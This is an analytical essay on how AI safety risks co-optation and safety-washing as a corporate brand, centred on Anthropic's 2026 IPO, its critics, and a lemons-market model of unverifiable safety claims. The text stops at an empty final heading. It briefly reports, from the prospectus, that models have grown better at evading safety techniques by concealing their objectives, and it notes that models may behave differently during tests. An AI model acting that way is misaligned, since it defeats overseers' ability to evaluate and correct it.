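# Co-optation risks as AI safety becomes a corporate and consumer brand

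## What co-optation means and how to tell when it has happened

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the harm that could follow if people lost control of systems more capable than themselves. In the 2000s and early 2010s, the few people working on it were computer scientists, philosophers, charitable donors and regulars on online forums such as LessWrong. Today the companies that build the most capable AI systems use the same vocabulary with customers, investors, job applicants and governments. This is partly a success for the movement, which wanted companies to take safety seriously. But companies can also talk about safety instead of changing what they do. Sociologists who study protest call that outcome co-optation, meaning that an organization wins a movement's acceptance or participation without making the changes the movement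 wants.

### Who wants what

The AI safety movement has never had a single program. For most of its history it played an "inside game", according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Researchers joined the leading companies and pressed for methods that make AI systems do what their developers intend, and for the computing power to work on those methods. Policy specialists joined government and think tanks to seek tests of dangerous capabilities and rules on transparency. They got some of this in an October 2023 US executive order, a British institute that evaluates AI models, and parts of the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Trump administration later rescinded the executive order.

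The protest group PauseAI wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems, and another group, Stop AI, campaigns against superintelligent AI altogether. In 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike, including Michael Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices.

These camps also disagree about the companies. Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US, told Transformer that some people in AI safety still sort companies into good ones and bad ones, although all of them take part in the same dangerous race. The writer and researcher Anton Leicht worries about the opposite problem, that a popular movement would tie reasonable organizations to protesters whom the public regards as cranks. (Sociologists call the part of a movement that goes further than its moderates in demands or tactics the radical flank.)

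Co-optation is harder to identify than it sounds because the same concession can satisfy one group and not another. If a company doubles the computing power of its safety team, the researcher who asked for it has what she wanted. PauseAI has gained nothing and may be worse off, because the company now has a better answer to its critics. Anyone who alleges co-optation therefore has to say which demand went unmet and who made it.

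### Three accounts

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the first full account of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The TVA was a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in the American South, and it needed local support to survive. Selznick defined co-optation as absorbing new people into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or existence. In what he called formal co-optation, outsiders receive a visible role and a share of the public responsibility, but no power. In informal co-optation, the organization quietly yields real influence to a group strong enough to damage it.

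The Tennessee Valley Authority's dealings with the region's agricultural colleges and established farm interests were largely informal, and they led the agency to drift away from some of its own conservation and land-use aims. People who use the word "co-optation" today tend to forget this part of Selznick's account. The people an organization absorbs can change it, and that possibility is the best argument a safety researcher has for joining an AI company.

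In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson turned co-optation into an outcome that researchers could code by defining it as acceptance without new advantages. He followed 53 American groups that had challenged the established order between 1800 and 1945 and measured their success on both counts. A group gained acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests" (quoted in Giugni, *The outcomes of social movements*, 1994). It gained new advantages if the people on whose behalf it acted gained anything during the challenge or in its aftermath.

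Alexa Trumpy, writing in 2008 about campaigns against corporations, moved the idea from politics to business. In her account, a company co-opts a movement when it keeps the movement's support without meeting its demands. Gamson asked whether the powerful accept the challenger, while Trumpy asks whether the challenger continues to approve of the powerful. For a company with a brand, the challenger's approval is the valuable kind. The company can easily grant a safety group a meeting, but a respected group's good opinion is something it can show to customers.

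### Gamson's four outcomes

Gamson's two measures combine into four possible results. The examples below are illustrations, and historians could argue about where each belongs.

| | The beneficiaries gain new advantages | The beneficiaries gain none |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accept the group** | *Full response.* General Motors recognizes the United Auto Workers in 1937 and raises pay. | *Co-optation.* Residents of some Buenos Aires districts join a city budget process that politicians use for patronage. |
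| **Opponents do not accept the group** | *Preemption.* The Townsend Movement loses its pension plan, but older Americans get Social Security. | *Collapse.* The American Railway Union loses the Pullman strike of 1894 and falls apart. |

The two labor cases are the simplest. Auto workers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, until the company agreed to bargain with their union. The railway workers faced a refusal to negotiate, then a court injunction and federal troops.

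In preemption, a movement fails to win its demands but the people it represents still benefit. The Townsend Movement began in 1934 and demanded $200 a month for Americans aged sixty or older, funded by a sales tax. Congress never enacted the plan, so the movement failed by its own narrow standard. But it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, and old people were much better off. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, uses the case to show how hard it is to define "success".

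Buenos Aires invited residents to help decide how to spend public money. Dennis Rodgers, who studied the process, found that political leaders in some districts used it to strengthen their ties with political clients. Residents in those districts gained little from taking part. One participant told Rodgers that people had begun to drop out once they saw projects being promoted for political support.

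Researchers have criticized Gamson's study on several grounds, some of which bear directly on applying his table to companies. Giugni points out that Gamson hardly used the four-part scheme in his statistics and mostly analyzed acceptance and new advantages separately. Morris Zelditch objected that a group's result may depend on what happens to other groups and on outside forces, as well as on its own conduct. Jack Goldstone reanalyzed the data and concluded that organization and tactics had no effect on success. He linked the timing of success to broad national crises. Others disputed the choice of indicators and complained that Gamson did not separate real gains from perceived ones.

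So the table can classify a result, but it cannot establish who caused it. If an AI company tightens its safeguards after a scandal or a new law, the safety movement may deserve little of the credit. Gains in safety are also harder to observe than gains in pay. The auto workers could check their pay, but what the public stands to gain from AI safety is a lower chance of an event that may never occur anyway.

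### What co-optation is not

Movements often become part of established organizations, laws and professions. This is called institutionalization, and it can happen with or without a loss of substance. The women's movement of the 1970s built shelters and health clinics, which hardly anyone would call a defeat. The same textbook chapter describes a rape crisis center where two subcultures formed among staff and volunteers, one that saw the center's purpose as helping victims and one that wanted to change the social structure it blamed for the violence. If such a center gets very good at helping victims but stops pursuing social change, it has institutionalized only part of the movement's aim, and its members will disagree about whether anything was lost. AI safety could split the same way, between people content to improve how each product behaves and people who think AI development as a whole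 is moving too fast.

Compromise differs from co-optation in what the two sides exchange. In an honest compromise, the movement gets part of what it asked for, knows which part, and can say what it gave up in return. *Managing Protest* (Balsiger 2014) sorts corporate responses to protest into avoidance, acquiescence, compromise, sidestepping, confrontation and prevention. This list helps correct the habit of calling everything short of surrender co-optation. For example, a company that publicly refuses a demand is confronting its critics, and they know its position.

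Greenwashing is misleading people about how good a product or company is for the environment. The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined the word in 1986 after noticing hotel cards that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake, a practice that also saved the hotel money on laundry. A company can greenwash without involving any environmentalists, but co-optation requires the participation of a movement or some of its members.

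"Safety-washing" applies the same idea to AI. It means presenting a company, product or piece of research as safer, or more relevant to safety, than it is. A company might choose whichever definition of safety is easiest to meet, or publicize a safety team to which it gives little power. Adam Scholl titled a LessWrong post "Safetywashing" in July 2022, and another forum writer came up with the term independently soon after. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues applied the word to research that presents a gain in general ability as progress on safety. The late 2025 article in Transformer mentions the concern that companies could use the work of safety advocates for safety-washing while they continue to build ever more powerful models. That would also be co-optation, because the companies would be using the work of the movement's sincere members to mislead people.

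Regulatory capture occurs when a government agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Selznick's informal co-optation looks much like this, seen from the agency's side. In the AI case, the practical difference is that fixing a captured regulator is up to legislatures and courts, while a movement that a company has co-opted may have to repair itself.

### Two ways a promise can come apart

None of these terms explains how an organization can have a policy and not follow it, often for years and without anyone telling an outright lie. *Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 paper by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, offers an explanation. Organizations adopt many of their policies, offices and procedures because funders, regulators and the public see them as marks of a properly run organization. These formal structures frequently contradict one another or get in the way of daily work, so managers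 keep them separate from that work. The policy satisfies outsiders, staff carry on much as before, and people inside and outside the organization avoid inspecting the arrangement too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling, and later writers call this version policy-practice decoupling.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell revised the idea in 2012, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. They observed that organizations face growing pressure to match practice to policy on a widening range of matters, from the natural world to employee morale. Empty policies are harder to maintain when auditors, journalists and employees all ask about them. Organizations therefore implement their policies, but another gap opens between the practice and its intended result, which Bromley and Powell call means-ends decoupling. They also use "symbolic adoption" for a policy that staff do not put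 into practice, and "symbolic implementation" for a practice that staff follow faithfully with little effect on the goal.

For example, a company might promise to test every new AI model for the ability to help build a biological weapon. If it skips the test to release a model sooner, it has broken its own policy. If it runs the test every time and publishes the scores, but the test cannot detect that ability, it has kept its promise and the public is no safer. A diligent journalist can expose the skipped test, but exposing the ineffective one takes someone who understands both weapons and testing. The company's own staff may sincerely believe the test works.

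For that reason, means-ends decoupling is probably the more serious danger for AI safety. It also complicates moral judgment. Co-optation suggests a clever company and a gullible movement, but here both can be honest and hardworking and still produce safety practices that don't make AI safer.

### Can a movement cooperate without being absorbed?

Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, question whether the powerful want to co-opt their critics at all. They define co-optation much as Gamson does, as absorbing challengers through seemingly cooperative practices that give them no new advantages. They see a flaw in this strategy, because a group that no longer looks independent and credible loses its legitimacy and becomes irrelevant, and its approval is then worth little. An elite that needs legitimacy from an outside source should therefore protect the group's independence. Holdo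 and Bengtsson call this situation "mutually assured autonomy" and think it occurs often.

The US civil rights movement of the 1960s fits the description. Its leaders worked with presidents while continuing to march, and their cooperation was valuable because they could withdraw it. Holdo's evidence comes from Rosario, Argentina, where city politicians let residents take part in budget decisions. *Reasons of Power* attributes the politicians' restraint to their interest in having independent participants and identifies a crisis of legitimacy as one of the causes. Earlier explanations had relied on politicians' ideology or the strength of the movements demanding participation.

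This argument gives AI companies a real defense. A firm that wants the public to believe in its safety work has a reason to want critics the public trusts, and to leave them free to criticize. Joining a company's consultation or taking a job there does not amount to co-optation.

The argument is weaker where an ally only has to appear independent. Holdo and Bengtsson's incentive to preserve a group's independence works when onlookers can easily tell whether the group is still independent. If they can't, a company can enjoy the legitimacy while the group slowly loses the ability to refuse. Outsiders know little about what goes on between an AI company and the researchers who depend on it for money, jobs or access to models, so the incentive is likely to be weaker there than in a city budget meeting that any resident can attend. Independence also doesn't guarantee influence, since a company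 can ignore a fully independent group.

The useful part of the objection is its distinction between two kinds of cooperation. *Repertoires*, a blog essay on how institutions respond to social movements, similarly separates inclusion with autonomy from inclusion with control, and calls only the second co-optation. Its other two types, repression and marginalization, cover movements that institutions shut out. In judging whether a movement has been co-opted, its ability to leave matters more than the fact that it was included.

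### Four questions

Together these ideas yield four questions to ask of any safety commitment.

1. **Did the promise keep its content?** A company can weaken the requirements behind a promise while the name stays the same, which is standards dilution. Jaffee (2012), who studied fair trade coffee, argues that co-optation takes mainly this form in movements that rely on labels and certification. The evidence is textual: earlier and later versions, side by side. Not every change is a retreat, since a company may learn that its first rule was a bad one. It matters whether the company announced the change, gave its reasons, and put something equally demanding in its place.

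2. **Did the company carry it out?** This is the test for policy-practice decoupling. It calls for records of what happened, ideally from someone other than the company.

3. **Did carrying it out reduce the danger?** This is the test for means-ends decoupling, and the hardest of the four to answer. Often the honest reply will be that nobody knows.

4. **Can the movement still object?** Here the evidence concerns money, jobs, access and legal freedom to speak. A group that could not survive the loss of a company's goodwill is in a poor position to risk it.

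The standard for the first two is the company's own promise, because the movement's factions could never agree on a common one. But a company that promised very little will pass easily, and one that promised a great deal and delivered most of it may look worse than a rival that did less, so the size of the original promise must also count.

The answers also need to be read together. If a company empties a promise of its content but the movement is still free to attack it, the result is a broken promise and a fight. If the promise keeps its wording and staff follow it but the danger is unchanged, the method is at fault and better science may fix it. Co-optation is clearest when a promise has lost its content or gone unfulfilled, and the people who once demanded it still give the company their approval because withholding it would now harm them too much.

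## How AI safety became a selling point

In AI, a movement's approval has commercial value only if customers, investors, job applicants or government officials act on it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has courted these groups most openly on safety. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. When it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, Daniela Amodei stressed its "safety-first" culture in her speech at the Nasdaq exchange. By the end of that day's trading, investors valued the company at about $1.76 trillion.

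### What Anthropic told investors

Before a US company can sell stock to the public, it must file a Form S-1, which contains a prospectus describing its business, finances and main risks. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so it is usually a better guide than an advertisement to how much a company values its reputation. But lawyers also list risks so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned, which means a frightening passage may reveal little about the company's sincerity.

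Anthropic says on the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, that its legal form fits its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. It is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

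The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In that section, Anthropic warns that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned as a result. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

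Companies would not put most of this in their marketing, but two close readers still found the filing evasive. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company said much less about the risks to everyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", along with its own willingness to bear real costs for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as an attempt to get credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

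It is unclear whether Anthropic's reputation for safety raised its valuation. In On the Media's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou*, a radio program from June 2026, the journalist Brian Merchant discussed how Anthropic had positioned itself as the "ethical AI company". According to the program, that image seemed to be paying off in a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Revenue growth is a simpler explanation, because it could attract investors who don't care about safety. Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

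Investors have a clearer reason to care about safety as something Anthropic could lose. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst described AI systems that act without permission as an operational risk that grows as customers give them more autonomy. An incident could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower sales and a loss of trust among business customers. The analyst thought investors could expect Anthropic to address the problem more fully than nearly all of its competitors because its brand relies so heavily on safety.

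### Business customers

MediaPost reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and other institutions, and that over a thousand of them spend more than $1 million a year on Claude. A firm that connects an AI model to its accounts or software has to worry that the model will leak data, invent figures or delete something important. It can test for only some of these failures beforehand, so the supplier's reputation matters. Gioino (2026) writes in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that Anthropic's safety-first positioning has assured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. That's plausible, but she offers no purchasing data to support it.

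"Safe" also means something narrower to these buyers than to the AI safety movement. A bank's purchasing department wants a model that follows the bank's instructions and keeps its information confidential, while the movement wants to lower the chance of a catastrophe that would harm people who were never customers. Some research serves both aims, such as work on making models follow instructions reliably. But a bank could get all the safety it pays for from a developer whose next model endangers everyone, and it would have no commercial reason to object.

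Even the narrower kind of safety may not keep customers for long. Matt Rogers, who runs the home-appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Quality matters too. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes the slow growth mainly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in quality. Users had disliked several versions of Claude, and OpenAI had released an impressive competitor.

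A reputation for safety may get a supplier onto a company's shortlist, but price and performance seem to matter a lot after that. Nobody has published the evidence needed to separate the effects of the three, such as contract records showing that buyers paid more for a model because they thought it was safer.

### Consumers

In its 2026 advertising, Anthropic tried at least two ways of asking the public for trust. In February it ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked the idea of a chatbot interrupting a conversation with ads, a joke viewers could understand without having an opinion about AI catastrophes. OpenAI had recently announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT.

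Another television ad, "There's hope in hard questions", was much darker. Gioino describes it as opening on a burning house, then showing a crowd under facial recognition, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones, while a narrator asked questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he first took it for satire. Gioino believes ordinary viewers came away thinking all AI companies, including Anthropic, were bringing about a dystopia. She cites no audience research, and Altman is a competitor, so neither reaction is much evidence of how the ad affected sales.

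The dispute with the Pentagon came closer to a real test. Anthropic had refused to give the US military blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had ordered the whole federal government to give up Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a national security risk. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the refusal. It takes this as a sign that consumers reward principled stands.

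Some people probably installed Claude out of conviction, but they were rewarding a position on surveillance and weapons, which isn't the same as judging Claude to be the safer product. A quarrel with the president also brings a lot of free publicity, which could raise installations whatever people thought of that position. A download chart ranks apps by new installations over a short period and doesn't measure how many people kept using the app or paid for it. The public evidence about subscriptions is too limited to show whether the effect lasted.

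Opinion polls don't show whether people would choose a safer assistant over a cheaper or more capable one. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good, and a Quinnipiac poll in which over three-quarters of Americans said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. These polls measure attitudes toward AI in general, and people evidently use AI that they don't trust, since use kept rising while opinion of it worsened. A better test would offer people several assistants that differ in price, ability and safety record, and see which they pick and what they pay. There is very little evidence of that kind so far, so claims that consumers will pay for safer AI are mostly guesswork.

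### Recruits

The clearest benefit of a reputation for safety has probably been in hiring. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Its followers came to see AI as one of the most neglected dangers. These people might have hesitated to work on powerful AI elsewhere, but Anthropic could offer them a moral reason to take the job.

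That appeal is also a liability, because an employee who joined for the mission has grounds to leave if the company seems to abandon it, and can damage the company by explaining why. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety concerns in September 2026 and made headlines around the world. PBS noted in its report on his departure that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. Several people who had worked at Anthropic or knew it well told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 employees.

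### Governments

The same reputation has brought Anthropic serious trouble with governments. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature" that people can understand only by mastering their fears. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as 404 Media reported. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks was accusing Anthropic of frightening officials into passing strict rules that only it could easily follow, which would shut out startups and developers who give their models away.

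Anthropic changed its tone for this audience. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) emphasized national leadership and wrote that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril". He also said he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance about making the most of applications that help people, such as medical advances.

It didn't prevent the break with the Pentagon four months later. Anthropic challenged the security designation in court, and in August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with it, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its freedom of speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company warns in its prospectus that the fight could cause "significant reputational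 harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic also tells investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The refusal that seems to have pleased app users is therefore also a business risk, by the company's own account. This counts against the view that Anthropic's safety talk is only marketing, since a firm that cared only about sales had good reason to give the Pentagon what it wanted. But after Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in the same month as the Pentagon dispute, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served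 its interests, in order "to show that they're open for business".

### How other developers present safety

Anthropic's largest competitors also advertise safety, but they tend to attach it to particular products rather than to the company's identity. Since 2023 Microsoft has sold businesses a service called Azure AI Content Safety, which screens text and images for hate, violence, sexual material and self-harm. Meta offers a filter called Llama Guard, which developers can download for free. Google has long described its approach to AI as "bold and responsible", and its subsidiary Google DeepMind publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy on which AI capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI publishes one too, and says its mission is to make sure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity.

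The companies offer parents controls over their children's use of chatbots. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting parents link their ChatGPT accounts to their teenagers', set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company a month earlier. In October, two months after Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, Meta announced that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters. Google lets parents manage younger children's access to its Gemini chatbot through their family accounts.

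Most of these features are easier to judge than a company's general claim to be responsible. A parent can check whether parental controls work, and a business can test a filter on its own examples. These features also address harms that customers already know about and that lawyers can sue over. None of them has much effect on whether a future model could escape human control, so a company could have excellent parental controls without addressing the AI safety movement's main worry.

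### The airline comparison

Gioino argues that Anthropic is repeating a mistake that airlines learned to avoid. An airline that advertises itself as safer than its rivals reminds passengers that planes crash, and they may then fear flying altogether. She draws on research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that airlines already followed unwritten advertising rules by the 1930s. Their ads left out mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work because any of these might remind people of crashes.

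Pan Am broke with this custom in the 1980s, when hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights, and ran a campaign advertising its safety and security. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, says the bombing finally persuaded the industry to give up the word "safe". Airlines still give safety information in the briefing before takeoff, which they have spent years turning into short films and songs.

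The comparison fits AI best when applied to the industry as a whole. When Dario Amodei warns about AI, people may hear a warning about every company's products. A critic quoted by Fortune blames him for adding to the public's dislike of AI, which has contributed to opposition to new data centers. Amodei has replied that people are unhappy because the industry hasn't yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. The polls can't settle this because they don't separate the effect of his warnings from the effects of job losses, electricity prices or bad experiences with chatbots.

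The airline comparison is much weaker as advice to Anthropic. Airlines advertised to nervous passengers, while most of Anthropic's money comes from organizations that employ people to compare risks. Gioino concedes that the company's message worked on engineers, safety researchers, corporate buyers and investors, though she suspects they would have trusted its motives anyway. If the warnings scare the general public, the whole industry shares the damage, while Anthropic keeps much of the benefit. That would explain why rivals complain about the warnings and why Anthropic has kept issuing them.

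The airlines' silence also did not help passengers in the 1930s, when flying was far more dangerous than it is now. Regulators who certified aircraft and investigators who published the causes of crashes did much to make it safer. Airlines today can avoid mentioning safety partly because travelers assume any licensed carrier is safe enough. AI buyers have no comparable system to rely on, so if every developer agreed to stop mentioning safety, customers would know less and no company would have to compete on safety.

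Cars may be a better comparison. Volvo has advertised safety for decades without putting people off driving, and buyers can look up how its cars did in crash tests. This suggests that a company can sell safety when customers can compare products and already accept the danger as part of life.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of the company's critics attacked its safety brand in *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). They wrote that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and that it warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its own promises and pressing lawmakers for rules that would benefit it.

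According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement. In its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center says only that it "joined" the coalition, but the contact addresses on the statement's website are the center's. The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Leaders of PauseAI also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

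The range of signers is impressive, but it limits what the signatures can prove. PauseAI's leaders want Anthropic to stop, while Verdon presumably doesn't and may object more to its warnings and its support for regulation. Some signers also run or have founded other AI companies. The signers could agree that the brand is misleading and still disagree about what a safe company would do.

The center made three charges. The first is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, and the prospectus is relevant here. Mowshowitz, who read the filing three weeks before the center's statement appeared, concluded that the core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that the company claimed it would otherwise lose to its rivals. The second charge is that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own, which anyone can check by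 comparing versions of its policy. The third is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. This is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint that the company wants rules too strict for anyone else to follow. Both criticisms could be true of different bills, but neither supports the other.

Anthropic's reply to its critics was more general. A spokesperson told Nolan, for an article published ten days after the statement, that the company had sought to create a "race to the top" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". The spokesperson said that Anthropic remained true to its vision of AI systems that put safety and humans at the center. This reply defends using safety as a brand, since companies cannot compete on a quality that none of them mentions, but it doesn't address the charges about pledges and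 lobbying.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signers, published his own criticism under his forum name on November 19, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than others, but he thinks anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. He also objects to how Anthropic talks about the danger. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, the closest Amodei came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Nolan notes that Amodei has elsewhere put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10%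 and 25%.

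## Why safety claims lose value when buyers cannot check them

Anthropic says it wants AI companies to compete on safety, while its critics say its own safety claims mislead people. Customers have very little evidence for deciding who is right. Economists have studied markets with this problem since 1970, when George Akerlof published a paper on "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. If buyers can't tell true claims from false ones, they will pay less for products whose claims are true, and companies that did the work behind their claims can lose money on it.

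### Why using a model doesn't reveal whether it is safe

Buyers can judge some qualities before they pay, such as the size of a screen. They learn about others by using the product, such as how long its battery lasts. A credence good has a quality that buyers can't judge even after using it. Free-range eggs are an example, because they taste much like other eggs and the shopper never sees the hens.

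After using a chatbot for a month, a user knows fairly well whether it writes clearly and how often it invents facts, but she has learned almost nothing about whether it would help a stranger build a biological weapon or whether it behaves differently during safety tests.

Waiting longer doesn't help much. Suppose one model has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance, and a buyer thinks she is equally likely to have either. After a year without a disaster, she should raise her estimate that she has the safer model from 50% to 50.2%. After ten such years, her estimate should be only about 52%.

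Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compared AI to aviation software, which passengers and most other customers can't evaluate either. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In many markets, they wrote, buyers who learn that a product is dangerous pay less for it or stop buying it, which gives companies a reason to invest in safety. Buyers can't respond this way if they can't assess the risk. Askell and colleagues added that a company may also be wrong about the safety of its own product, which matters more for AI than for most goods.

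People have trouble choosing well even when the hidden quality is much simpler than safety. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked participants to do tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each of ten rounds, participants could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Those who knew nothing about the individual systems used AI too little when bad ones were rare and too much when they were common. Showing participants each system's accuracy, while still hiding the quality of its data, helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

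Participants who saw both scores avoided the bad systems, but they still handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The experiment also made systems easier to judge by showing participants afterward how well a system had done, which is feedback buyers can't get about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

### What an empty claim does to an honest one

A hypothetical example shows how such a market can fail. Suppose buyers will pay 8 more for an AI product they are sure is safe. Doing real safety work and telling people about it costs a company 6, while making an empty claim costs 1.

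If every claim is true, buyers pay the full 8 and a careful firm gains 2. A careless firm that makes the same claim gains 7, so other firms have a reason to copy it. If half the claims are empty, and buyers know this but can't tell which half, a claim is worth half as much to them and they pay only 4 extra. The careful firm then loses 2, while the careless one still gains 3.

| Share of claims that are true | Extra that buyers pay | Careful firm's result | Careless firm's result |
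|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | +2 | +7 |
| 75% | 6 | 0 | +5 |
| 50% | 4 | −2 | +3 |
| 25% | 2 | −4 | +1 |

Once more than a quarter of claims are empty, a company that cares only about profit will stop doing the safety work but keep making the claim. This makes the remaining claims less believable, and the premium falls again. Eventually nobody does the work, even though buyers would have paid 8 for something that cost 6.

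*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies Akerlof's reasoning to AI agents that hire other agents based on their advertised skills. In its opening example, an agent pays for a summary of contract clauses and gets one that is fluent but wrong. Nothing in the exchange reveals the error, so a cheap agent can advertise the same skill as a good one.

Making customers care more about safety would not fix this. The careless firm is 5 ahead in every row of the table because it receives the same premium as the careful firm and spends 5 less. If public alarm raised the premium from 8 to 12, both would earn 4 more and the gap would stay the same. A safety claim is a useful signal only when making it costs a dishonest company more than an honest one.

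A penalty can do that. If a company pays 20 when someone exposes a false claim, and the premium is back at 8, lying earns an average of 7 minus 20 times the chance of exposure. Lying therefore loses money once that chance passes 35%. A company able to do the real work should switch to it once the chance passes 25%, because lying then earns less than the 2 it could make honestly. With a penalty of 10, lying loses money only if the chance of exposure passes 70%. With a penalty below 7, lying is profitable even if exposure is certain.

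A company that makes a false safety claim could face a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of customers, but only if somebody can check the claim. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that claims nobody can verify could worsen a "race to the bottom" among developers and push the public into blindly trusting or rejecting AI.

The model leaves out at least two reasons a company might invest in safety. It treats safety work as a pure cost, but some of that work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. It also assumes companies want only profit, which Askell and colleagues call a worst case that they don't find plausible. A company whose leaders believe in the work might accept a loss of 2 for years if its investors allowed it. Recruits are also better informed than customers, because they see the work from inside once they join. That may be one reason Anthropic's reputation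 has helped it more clearly in hiring than in sales.

### Half-truths and silence

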